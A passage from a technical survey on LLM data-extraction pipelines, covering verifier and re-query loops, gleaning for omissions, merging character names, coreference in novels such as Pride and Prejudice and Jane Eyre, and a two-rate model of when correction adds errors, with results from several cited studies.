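Hooman and colleagues tested the pipeline on 4,033 note-finding pairs that a clinician had labelled. The loop raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849 and barely changed recall, which went from 0.705 to 0.702. By these figures, the Extractor produced about 153 false positives, and the loop removed about 65 of them along with roughly two true findings. An older rule-based program had almost the same precision as the pipeline with the loop, 0.846, but a recall of only 0.613.

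The Verifier sent 367 claims, or 9.1%, to the Refiner:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Resolved with the answer unchanged | 226 |
| Resolved with the answer changed | 80 |
| Unresolved after five rounds | 59 |
| Technical error | 2 |

The last two groups, 1.5% of all claims, were flagged for human review. For the 59 unresolved claims, the answer had kept switching between yes and no. Counting the 226 unchanged claims as resolved is generous, because the Refiner kept answers that the Verifier had objected to. Some of these objections were surely mistaken, but others may have been right.

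#### What the Verifier caught

Of the 367 claims, 60.5% failed the support check and only 2.2% cited evidence that the program could not find in the note, so most of the failures were not fabrications. The evidence matched weakly for 12.5% of claims, and 3.5% had no evidence. A claim could have more than one problem.

In Hooman and colleagues' worked example, the Extractor reported abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. A grounding check would have accepted the quotation because it was genuine, but it describes rectal bleeding. The support check rejected it, the Refiner changed the answer to no, and the Verifier accepted the correction, which matched the clinician's label.

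For 189 of the flagged claims (51.5%), the Extractor had answered no but the Verifier found possible evidence for a yes. Flagging these claims did not raise overall recall. Hooman and colleagues also reviewed 571 uncertain negative answers from the Extractor. The review recovered five missed findings but added 35 false ones.

#### Corrected and spoiled answers

The paper also counts how many answers the pipeline corrected and how many right answers it spoiled:

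| Finding | Precision before | Precision after | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 0.79 | 0.84 | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 0.80 | 0.94 | 20 | 1 |
| Rectal pain | 0.47 | 0.65 | 43 | 8 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2 | 7 |
| Constipation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight loss | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1 | 3 |
| Family history | 0.42 | 1.00 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 0.764 | 0.849 | 98 | 35 |

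The loop corrected about 27% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 1% of the right ones. The net gain of 63 answers agrees with the changes in precision and recall. Over half of that gain came from rectal pain, where more than half of the Extractor's positive answers were wrong. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, where the Extractor was already precise, the loop corrected seven answers and spoiled 15.

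These 133 changes are 53 more than the 80 changed answers in the table of outcomes. The paper does not explain the difference, but the oscillating claims probably account for it. After five rounds, an answer that switches in every round is the opposite of what it was at the start. If 53 of the 59 oscillating claims ended that way, the totals would match, and about 40% of the changes behind the published scores would belong to claims that the pipeline had marked as unresolved.

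#### Would it work on a novel?

The notes were short (a median of 383 tokens), so the Verifier could read each in full. A chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* averages about 2,600 tokens, which is still manageable, but evidence about a character may be spread across many chapters. The questions were also easier to control than most questions about fiction, because each had two possible answers and came from a fixed list of seven, whereas a novel's list of scenes or quotations is open-ended.

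The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the Extractor, judge and Refiner. It is small and old. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors for a loop to correct, though it might also judge them better. Replacing it with a 14-billion-parameter model from another company gave similar final scores. One clinician provided all the labels, and family history had only 18 positive cases, so its perfect precision is based on about three correct answers.

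### Loops on whole books

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of data extracted from whole novels with and without a re-query loop. Yeh and colleagues ran correction loops on novels, but they ran each loop only once and did not ask the model for a better quotation. Two other projects come closer to making this comparison.

*R²* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turns novels into screenplays with GPT-4o mini. It extracts events and character profiles chapter by chapter, then runs a loop of up to four rounds. In each round, the model looks for inconsistencies in its output and suggests changes, a program retrieves the relevant part of the chapter, and the model rewrites the faulty passage.

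Lin and colleagues compared the resulting screenplays with those of three other systems, and both GPT-4o and human readers preferred theirs overall. This comparison provides little evidence about extraction, because two of the other systems received the same extracted events. The results were also mixed on consistency, which the loop is meant to improve. Human readers scored one of the other systems, Dramatron, higher on consistency (66.7% to 55.6%), while GPT-4o scored it lower.

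In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested a verifier on question answering rather than extraction. Their system answers questions that require evidence from distant chapters of a book. They developed it with 80 questions about Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty*, a novel of about 60,000 words, and had a language model flag answers that contradicted the reference answers or concerned the wrong events.

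The second version of the system had no verifier, and the judge flagged 22% of its answers. The third version had a better search and a verifier that tested each passage against every condition in the question. It found more of the necessary chapters (69%, up from 52%), but the share of flagged answers rose to 40%. About half of the flagged answers were statements that something was "not found". The verifier had often rejected correct passages because the book did not use the question's words. In one case, it looked for a "third sort" of man, a phrase not in the novel.

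Sumit and colleagues removed the separate verifier. In the final version, the model gets the passages and a checklist and writes its answer in one call, and the system retries once with more passages if part of the answer is missing. The judge flagged 21% of these answers, almost the same share as before the verifier was added. The versions differed in other ways too, so the verifier may not explain the whole rise to 40%. But an extraction pipeline could fail in the same way if its verifier rejected a scene in which Darcy behaves proudly unless the novel also stated that he is proud.

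## Finding missed items and joining duplicate names

Verifier loops check only the items that a pipeline has already extracted, so they cannot detect that Jane is missing from the record of the ball. Finding an omission requires a step that searches the source again. Verifier loops also miss duplicates, because "Jane" and "Miss Bennet" can each be a correct entry, and the error is visible only when someone compares the two.

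Omissions are easier to find when the schema is a fixed set of questions. In Hooman and colleagues' clinical pipeline, a missed symptom is recorded as a "no", which the Verifier can test. An open-ended list of characters or quotations has no entry for a missed item, leaving nothing to test. Asking about each character in each scene would create such entries, but it takes many more calls and can lead a model to overcount, as Mian and colleagues found.

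### Asking what is missing

Gleaning is repeated extraction in which a model sees the source and its own earlier list, and then adds what it missed. In *DocETL*, Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source system that rewrites document-processing pipelines to make them more accurate. Its version of gleaning has four steps:

1. The model extracts a list from the document.
2. A separate call, the validator, receives the original request, the list and a validation prompt for the task, such as "Does this summary include all instances of misconduct from the document?" It decides whether the list needs work and, if so, describes what to improve.
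3. The model revises the list, with the earlier request, answer and feedback in view.
4. The validator checks again. The loop ends when the validator asks for no further changes or after a set number of rounds.

For the exchange at the ball, the first list might contain Elizabeth, Darcy and Bingley. The validator would reply that "the eldest Miss Bennet" is missing, and the model would add Jane. Asking "What did you miss?" is riskier because the question implies that something is missing. If the list was complete, the model might wrongly add Mr. Wickham to answer it. A validator that can approve the list reduces this risk, but it is also a language model, so it can overlook Jane or report that someone is missing who isn't in the exchange.

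Shankar and colleagues report that their optimised pipelines were 21% to 80% more accurate than the alternatives on four tasks, mostly using GPT-4o mini. These gains came from whole pipelines, and the largest improvement in recall did not involve gleaning. The task was to find 41 types of clause in 50 legal contracts. The optimiser replaced one large request with 21 narrower ones, each covering one to three related types of text:

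| Pipeline | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for all 41 types | 0.34 | 0.43 | $0.08 |
| 21 narrower requests | 0.40 | 0.72 | $1.46 |

Gleaning was part of the pipeline for another task, choosing ten positive and ten negative reviews of a video game. The share of invented review numbers fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. But that pipeline also began splitting the reviews into chunks, and the problems the validator flagged were consistently about the order of the reviews, so the result is weak evidence about omissions.

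Shankar and colleagues also tried ten gleaning pipelines on the contracts, along with 20 pipelines that divided the task in other ways. Two thirds of the 30 had better recall than the single request, but none had better recall than the 21 narrower requests. A chart in the paper shows each pipeline's precision and recall and marks those that used gleaning, but the text has no separate accuracy figures for gleaning and no count of the false items it added.

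*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents MOAR, a newer optimiser for the same system. The original optimised a pipeline one part at a time and only for accuracy. MOAR tests changes to the whole pipeline and looks for good combinations of accuracy and cost. It adds 18 kinds of rewrite to the original 13, including replacing a model call with ordinary code and cutting irrelevant text before it reaches the model. It scores each candidate pipeline on 40 sample documents with a measure that the user supplies, whereas the original relied on a model's judgment.

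On the contracts, MOAR reached an F1 of 0.76, against 0.47 for the original optimiser. Most of this gain probably came from better models. The original used only GPT-4o mini, while MOAR could choose from 11 models, and the best of these, running the user's simple one-request pipeline, came within five points of MOAR's score. For a builder worried about omissions, a stronger model is therefore worth trying before more passes. Gleaning was not among the most common rewrites in MOAR's best pipelines. It was one of five changes in the most accurate pipeline for correcting clinical notes, but a simpler agent without MOAR's search method found that pipeline.

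The clearest evidence on false additions comes from a related step. In Hooman and colleagues' review of uncertain negative answers, only one addition in eight was right.

### Long lists from whole books

Gleaning works on text that the model can read in one call. *Recall Them All* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2025) studies lists whose items are scattered through an entire book or series, such as all of Harry Potter's friends. A longer manuscript by Singhania and colleagues gives the full results of their method, L3X. They tested it with Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, on 11 books and series, including *Pride and Prejudice*, and compiled the answer keys mainly from fan sites.

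The first stage tries to miss as little as possible:

1. A program splits the book into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 characters. It attaches to each one the names of people and places from the ten passages before it, since dialogue often leaves the speakers unnamed.
2. A search program retrieves the 500 passages most relevant to the person and the relation, such as "Harry Potter" and "friend".
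3. The model reads the top passages two at a time and lists every name that fits.
4. The program adds the passages that yielded the most names to its search query and ranks the pool again, which brings up similar passages for the model to read next.
5. The pipeline repeats the process with five wordings of the query and pools all the names.

The second stage removes false names. For each candidate, the program searches the book again for passages that mention both people and suggest the relation. It keeps a doubtful candidate if these passages resemble the ones that support the strongest candidates.

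| Output | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model's memory alone, without the book | 48% | 34% |
| After the first stage | 84% | 14% |
| After the second stage, with the list cut to at least half right | 50% | 50% or more |
| After the second stage, with the list cut to at least 80% right | 37% | 80% or more |

The first stage finds nearly all the true names it can, because only 88% of them appear anywhere in the 500 retrieved passages. Removing the false names also loses many true ones. Friendship is harder to extract than the average relation, and at its rates the first stage would find about 49 of Harry's 57 friends. A list in which half the names were right would include about 20 of them.

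In the same experiment, extracting with five wordings of the query instead of one raised first-stage recall from 76.2% to 83.6% but lowered precision from 20.5% to 13.7%. For a relation with 100 true names, this would mean about seven more true names and 230 more false ones. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over lists of very different lengths and the fan sites omit some minor characters. The extra passes were still worthwhile because of the second stage. When the final list was cut so that at least half its names were correct, recall was 48.6% with five wordings and 44.0% with one.

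About 41% of the names from the first stage did not appear in the book at all. Some were invented, and others were phrases such as "X's sister". A simple text search would remove them and, by a rough calculation, raise precision from 14% to 23%. Correcting most of the remaining errors requires judging how the person is related to the subject. Of the names the best version accepted, about 60% were right, 30% belonged to someone with a different relation to the subject, such as Dumbledore listed as one of Harry's parents, and only 10% were entirely wrong.

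When Singhania and colleagues gave Llama two supporting passages and asked whether each statement was correct, it rejected so many true names that recall at 50% precision fell to 32%. Ranking the names by how often and how confidently the model had produced them gave 49% recall at the same precision, almost as good as the more elaborate second stage.

Results also depended on how often a character was mentioned. For the harder relations, such as friends and opponents, recall at 50% precision was about 40% for frequently mentioned characters and 13% for the rest.

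The model's memory helped with famous books but was not essential. On the Void Trilogy, a science-fiction series with little coverage online, Llama identified 12% of the names without the text and 82% with it. Model size mattered more, since the 8B version of Llama found fewer than half of the names.

### One person or two

A list pooled from many passages contains many names for the same people, so the names have to be grouped by person. A splitting error leaves one person's names in separate groups, and a merging error puts two people's names in the same group. The table shows both errors in an invented novel about two sisters, Anna and Clara Moss. The other characters call Anna "Miss Moss" because she is the elder.

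| Person | Names in the records | The pipeline's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Moss | Anna, Anna Moss, Miss Moss | Anna + Anna Moss |
| Clara Moss | Clara, Clara Moss | Clara + Clara Moss + Miss Moss |
| Dr. Hale | Dr. Hale, the doctor | Dr. Hale, with "the doctor" separate |
| Captain Voss | Captain Voss | Captain Voss |

One way to score the grouping is to count pairs of names:

- Identity precision is the share of joined pairs that belong to the same person. The pipeline joined four pairs, one in Anna's group and three in Clara's. Two are right, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50.
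- Identity recall is the share of true pairs that the pipeline joined. Anna's names form three true pairs, Clara's one and Hale's one. The pipeline joined two of these five, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40.

If the pipeline instead put all five Moss names in one group, it would join ten pairs, four of them correctly. Precision would fall to 0.40 and recall would double to 0.80, but one sister would no longer be listed as a separate character. A builder who tracked only the number of leftover duplicates would mistake this for an improvement.

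That merge would also change the network of characters, in which a link's strength is the number of scenes that two people share:

| Link | Correct network | After merging the sisters |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Clara | 6 scenes | Gone |
| Anna and Dr. Hale | 4 scenes | "Miss Moss" and Dr. Hale, 4 scenes |
| Clara and Captain Voss | 5 scenes | "Miss Moss" and Captain Voss, 5 scenes |

Merging two characters by mistake can remove the strongest link in a network and make one woman seem to divide her time between two men. The mistake would be serious in *Pride and Prejudice*, because Elizabeth's links to Jane and to Darcy are the strongest, and about equal, in Mian and colleagues' network of conversations. Merging the sisters would delete the link between them and connect both Bingley and Darcy to the same woman.

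The evidence that identifies a character may be far from the scene where the name appears. In nineteenth-century usage, "Miss" with a surname normally meant the eldest unmarried daughter. If Anna marries in chapter 20, "Miss Moss" means her sister Clara from then on, so any rule that assigns the name to one character for the whole book will be wrong in part of it. The literary researchers on Mian and colleagues' team counted names by hand and attributed "Miss Bennet" to Elizabeth only where it referred to her.

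### Grouping with and without the passages

A model given only a list of names can join "Jane" and "Jane Bennet", but it has to guess who "Miss Bennet" is unless it learned *Pride and Prejudice* in training. Story Ribbons groups names from a list alone, and it left "Polyphemus" and "Cyclops" as two characters.

Shankar and colleagues' system can supply the missing context. Its "resolve" step shows the model two names with the text of the records they came from and has it judge whether the names refer to the same person. A second prompt has the model choose a standard name for each group of matching names. They developed this for police files, where "Officer Smith" and "J. Smith" may be the same officer, and two different officers may share a name.

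The paper doesn't compare this method with grouping by names alone, so the benefit of the extra text is unknown. In its closest result, the resolve step reduced 233 labels for paranormal events, such as "UFO Sighting" and "Category: UFO Sighting", to 83 (a table in the paper gives the starting number as 164). The drop shows that the step joined many labels, but not how many of the joins were right. The journalists and engineers who work on the police files use their own clustering program, followed by human annotation.

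Comparing every pair of names also takes a lot of computation. A network that Mian and colleagues built automatically from *Pride and Prejudice* has 187 nodes, but the novel's annotators counted 55 characters. Some of the extra nodes may be people the annotators did not count, but others are probably duplicates. Checking every pair of the 187 would take 17,391 comparisons, and each would need its own passages.

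Shankar and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by skipping pairs whose text isn't similar enough. They set the similarity threshold to keep 95% of the duplicates in a sample, but the sample consists of pairs that already look alike. If a character has two very different names, that pair could be left out of both the sample and the comparisons.

The system also skips comparisons that earlier answers make unnecessary. If A matches B and B matches C, it treats A and C as the same. This reduces the number of model calls but lets a single mistake spread. Once "Miss Bennet" has matched both "Jane" and "Elizabeth", the system merges the two sisters into one person without the model comparing them.

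### Coreference across a whole novel

A coreference system starts from the text instead of a list of names. It finds every mention of a person, including pronouns and descriptions such as "her sister", and groups those that refer to the same person, so each group should contain one character's mentions from the whole text. Because the system decides mention by mention, it can in principle link "Miss Bennet" to Jane in one scene and to Elizabeth in another.

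Mian and colleagues compared BookNLP, a program for literary texts that includes a coreference system, with GPT-4o mini on *Pride and Prejudice*. BookNLP's counts of each character's names had a correlation of 0.95 with the hand counts, against 0.82 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was better at finding sentences in which characters discuss someone, with 0.79 against 0.64. Both methods used a correct list of characters, which a pipeline would have to produce itself for a new book.

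The same program failed badly on *Jane Eyre*, whose heroine narrates the story as "I". BookNLP put many of Jane's mentions in a group that contained no name, so nothing connected them with "Jane". The researchers joined the groups by hand and compared the correlations with the hand counts:

| What the program counted | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Actions | 0.52 | 0.89 |
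| Speech | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Thoughts and feelings | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The overall correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.86, and Jane regained her central place in the network. A test of names alone would not have detected the problem, because the split did not affect names. GPT-4o mini did not solve the problem either, and undercounted the novel's thoughts and feelings by about 80%. Mian and colleagues excluded novels with first-person narrators from their larger study.

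A builder can tell the pipeline who the narrator is and have it treat "I" as that person, which should fix most of this split in a book like *Jane Eyre*. The rule must exclude dialogue and letters, where "I" is usually someone else. It also needs adjusting for books such as *Wuthering Heights*, in which Lockwood and Nelly Dean both narrate.

A more general difficulty is coreference, or linking mentions of the same person or thing, when those mentions lie far apart. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that emphasised such cases. Ten systems competed on 27 datasets in 19 languages. Four used large language models, but more traditional systems, trained specifically for coreference, still performed better.

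Even these texts are much less demanding than a novel. Novák and colleagues measure an entity's range, the number of words between its first and last mention. In the dataset with the longest ranges, taken from French novels, 95% of entities have a range of at most 11,583 words. Elizabeth Bennet's range is close to the full 122,000 words of *Pride and Prejudice*. Long examples are scarce because annotators must keep track of every entity as they read. Some projects therefore cut documents into pieces, and one project annotated links only within 13 sentences.

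Researchers have begun to study coreference in full-length texts. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) addresses complete works of French fiction, and BookCoref is a dataset of long texts. The competition left out BookCoref because it annotates only characters, so the competition's results don't show whether a traditional system or a language model is better at following characters through a whole book.

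For now, a reasonable design is to run coreference within each chapter and then have a strong model compare the resulting groups, using a few passages from each. Every record should also keep the name exactly as it appeared and the chapter it came from. A later step can join two groups that the pipeline left apart, but if the pipeline overwrites "Miss Moss" with "Clara" in every record, identifying which scenes were Anna's requires going back to the book.

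## When correction removes errors and when it adds them

Any step that changes records can introduce errors into correct ones as well as fix incorrect ones, and Hooman and colleagues' clinical loop did both. Whether such a loop is worth running depends on how often it does each and how accurate the records were beforehand.

### The two-rate model

Suppose that a share *a* of a pipeline's records is right, and that a correction step then goes over all the records once. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong records that the step makes right. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of right records that it makes wrong. Afterwards, the right records consist of those that stayed right, a(1 − γ), and those that the step corrected, (1 − a)c. The new accuracy is therefore

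a′ = a(1 − γ) + (1 − a)c

The step helps if the gain, (1 − a)c, is larger than the loss, aγ. Rearranged, this condition is

a < c / (c + γ)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, above which correction adds more errors than it removes. The clinical loop corrected about 27% of wrong answers and made about 1% of right ones wrong, so its break-even accuracy is about 96%. If it had made 5% of right answers wrong, the break-even accuracy would have been about 84%.

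Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) and Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026) set out this model independently. Both built on *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

The equation is simple arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of records scored before and after the step. Reitich stresses that both scores must be for the same items, because a net change in accuracy doesn't determine how often the step corrects wrong values or how often it spoils right ones. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, for example, the grading model raised accuracy from 73.3% to 80.5%. It could have done this by correcting 27% of the wrong values and spoiling none of the right ones, or by correcting all of the wrong values and spoiling 27% of the right ones. With an extractor that was already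 95% accurate, the first pair of rates would raise accuracy to 96%, and the second would lower it to 75%.

### Where the rates come from

If a loop changes only flagged records, each rate is the product of two others:

- c = the catch rate (the share of wrong records that the verifier flags) × the repair rate (the share of those that the repair makes right)
- γ = the false-alarm rate (the share of right records that the verifier flags) × the damage rate (the share of those that the needless repair makes wrong)

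If a verifier has a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and the repair step has a repair rate of 0.8 and a damage rate of 0.2, then c is 0.64, γ is 0.02, and the break-even accuracy is 97%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 records from extractors of different quality.

| Right before | Wrong records flagged | Right records flagged | Share of flags that are justified | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after |
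|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 192 | 14 | 878 |
| 850 | 120 | 85 | 59% | 96 | 17 | 929 |
| 950 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 32 | 19 | 963 |
| 980 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 13 | 20 | 973 |

The same loop raises an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.929 but lowers one of 0.98 to 0.973. The verifier is equally good in every row, but a better extractor leaves it fewer errors to find, so a larger share of its flags fall on correct records. A team that switches to a better extraction model should therefore measure its correction loop again.

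A correction loop can be safe despite false alarms if its repairs seldom introduce errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector that reads a model's internal activity flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When told that a step looked suspicious, the model fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong steps, about 21, but with most wordings of the prompt it kept all 22 correct steps correct. A loop like this fixes few errors, but it can be applied to the output of a very accurate extractor.

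Splitting the rates this way doesn't work if the repair can change unflagged records. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong maths answers as wrong. Yet it corrected 29% of them when asked to check and fix its solutions, because this request let it rework every problem. The same applies to a re-query that rewrites a whole record.

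### Testing the model

To predict the effect of several rounds, Yang and colleagues assume that c and γ stay constant and that each round depends only on the current answer. Accuracy then moves towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. With the example rates, 85% rises to 92.9%, 95.6% and 96.5% over three rounds, while 98% falls to 97.3% and then 97.1%. With a perfect verifier, γ is zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

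Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and used them to predict the results of five rounds on eight benchmarks. The predictions were close. Each round showed the model only its latest answer, which suited the assumptions. A retry loop that passes on earlier error messages differs because the model also sees information from previous rounds. The errors that remain after one round may also be harder to fix than those already corrected.

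Li's results suggest that c can fall as models improve. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 27% of its errors in one attempt and 68% within three rounds. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 17% in one attempt and 20% within three rounds. Li's explanation is that GPT-3.5's errors were mostly miscalculations, while most of the DeepSeek model's came from misunderstanding the problem or from faulty logic. But the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors, so the difference after one attempt could be chance. Li tested correction only on wrong answers, so γ is unknown.

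Both rates depend on the task and on the information the correction step receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. In a programming test, Llama broke 28 of 357 working programs when it revised them alone, and 100 when it also received Mistral's material.

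Reitich also used the rates from a mix of easy and hard problems to predict accuracy at a single difficulty level. These predictions were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 when each level had its own rates. An extraction pipeline similarly needs separate rates for quotations, speakers and dates, because an average over all fields can hide the fact that a loop improves one field and damages another.

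In a larger test, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Two results from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, illustrate the importance of γ:

| Model | Accuracy before | c | γ | Break-even | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
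| OLMo 3.1 32B | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |

Llama fixed a larger share of its errors, but its accuracy still fell. Zhang also tested five wordings of the request on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on mathematics and general reasoning. Only models with a γ below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy when they repeatedly corrected themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. Telling GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before revising it cut γ from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

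### A correction loop checked by hand

Most evaluations of correction loops count every flag as an error found. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked the flags by hand. They asked GPT-5.4 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. The task was question answering rather than extraction, and GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers from memory. The answers then went through a loop much like those in extraction pipelines:

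1. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answer into single claims.
2. For each claim about the guidelines, a program retrieved the five most relevant passages.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it open.
4. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the new answer went back to the first step, for up to three rounds.

The researchers ran each question three times with each of four search methods, for a total of 1,920 runs. They then audited all 606 claims that the verifier had refuted in the first round, and an internist confirmed the hallucinations.

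| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The guideline does not contradict the claim, and another source supports it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the search method, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims the verifier flagged were true hallucinations. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have given about twice the real number. The best method searched only the relevant section of the relevant guideline, much as an extraction pipeline can search only the chapter that a record cites. Someone building an extraction pipeline who treats the source as the authority would also want to catch claims taken from other sources or editions, and by that standard 61% of the flags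 were useful.

False alarms made up so many of the flags because errors were rare, not because the verifier often flagged correct claims. It accepted 14,274 claims, most of them correct, so the 235 false alarms were less than 2% of the correct claims.

#### What the corrections did

The same claim often appeared in several runs, so the 606 flags concerned only 160 different claims. Of these, 59 were hallucinations and 75 were correct claims that the verifier wrongly flagged.

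| After correction | Hallucinations | Right claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The repair rate was 64%, and the damage rate was 20%, as in the invented example. Another 17 correct claims became vaguer than necessary.

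At the end, the verifier still refuted 76 claims, of which 49 were errors and 27 had been correct from the start. Of the 49 errors, 26 were hallucinations that the loop had failed to fix, and 17 (35%) had been introduced by correction.

#### The headline result

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, counting only errors that the verifier was still flagging. To estimate how many it had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and judged five to be wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong.

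If each of those claims were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 963 claims, though even 95 would be almost twice the number of known errors. It also depends on one doctor's judgment.

Masimov and colleagues also conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. When both are counted as claims, the known errors fell from 284 to 49. If the loop did not change the 452 undetected errors, the total fell by about a third, from about 736 to 501. The 17 errors introduced by correction would then be about 3% of the errors in the final answers.

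#### Convergence and correctness

A loop converges when the verifier flags no more problems. Between 85% and 95% of the runs converged, depending on the search method. A run can converge because the repair worked, because the new wording is too vague to refute, or because the verifier missed an error. For example, if a verifier flags a record stating that Darcy is jealous at the ball, it might accept a change from "jealous" to "affected by the evening", but the record would then be useless.

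False alarms can make the loop converge on an error. If the verifier rejects a correct value, the loop can converge only if the verifier changes its verdict or the extractor changes the value. The number of converged records therefore measures how often the extractor and verifier end up agreeing. Measuring how often they are right requires checking a sample against the source.

#### What carries over to extraction

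The error rates do not carry over to extraction, because GPT-5.4 was recalling guidelines, while an extraction model is given the text. A verifier for a novel can also read a whole chapter instead of five retrieved passages, which should prevent some false alarms. But a false flag does damage in the same way, by leading a model to change a correct value, and the next check may accept the result. The audit method also applies to extraction. A builder who checks a few hundred flags by hand, along with a random sample of accepted records, can estimate all four rates that make up c and γ, though neither sample would reveal omissions.

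### Choosing a verifier

#### The same model

Having a model check its own work is convenient but risky. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model judged its own answer and, if it judged the answer wrong, looked for the first faulty step and continued from there. They also tried asking for nine verdicts instead of one. The break-even column below comes from applying the two-rate model to their results.

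| The loop revised an answer if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single verdict was "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Any of nine verdicts was "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Most of nine were "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 33% |
| All nine were "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37% |

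Under every rule, the share of right answers the loop broke was larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. Results were worst when the loop ended without the model approving an answer. The loop broke 51% of the right answers when the model rejected the answer but could not find a faulty step, and 77% when the loop ran out of rounds. Restoring the original answer in these cases produced a net gain at nearly every round. An extraction loop can likewise restore the original value and mark it as doubtful if the checks never pass.

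These models had no source text to consult, so their results may be worse than those of a model rereading a chapter. Hooman and colleagues used one model as both Extractor and Verifier, and their loop improved the data.

#### Several runs

Combining several checks should help if their errors are independent. With three independent checks at the example rates, a majority vote would catch 90% of the errors and wrongly flag 3% of the correct records. The loop would then raise accuracy from 98% to 98.9% instead of lowering it.

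A model often makes the same mistake each time it runs. If Samanta and colleagues' nine verdicts had been independent and each as good as the single verdict, a majority vote would have flagged over 85% of wrong answers and left over 85% of right ones alone. The actual figures were both about 70%. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three models that selected genes from statistical results gave nearly identical answers in repeated runs, but some of those answers had no genes in common with the reference list.

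In Masimov and colleagues' tests, a single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 known hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents. But each run generated its own first answer, so some runs missed a hallucination only because their answer did not contain it. Running a verifier three times over one fixed set of records might therefore help less. The 59 known hallucinations also exclude any that no run flagged.

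Pooling flags from several search methods brings in more false alarms too. Agreement between the methods helped to separate these from real errors, as 56% of claims flagged with all four methods were hallucinations, compared with 26% of claims flagged with only one. A builder could send every flagged record to a person but let the program change only those that several checks have flagged.

#### A different model

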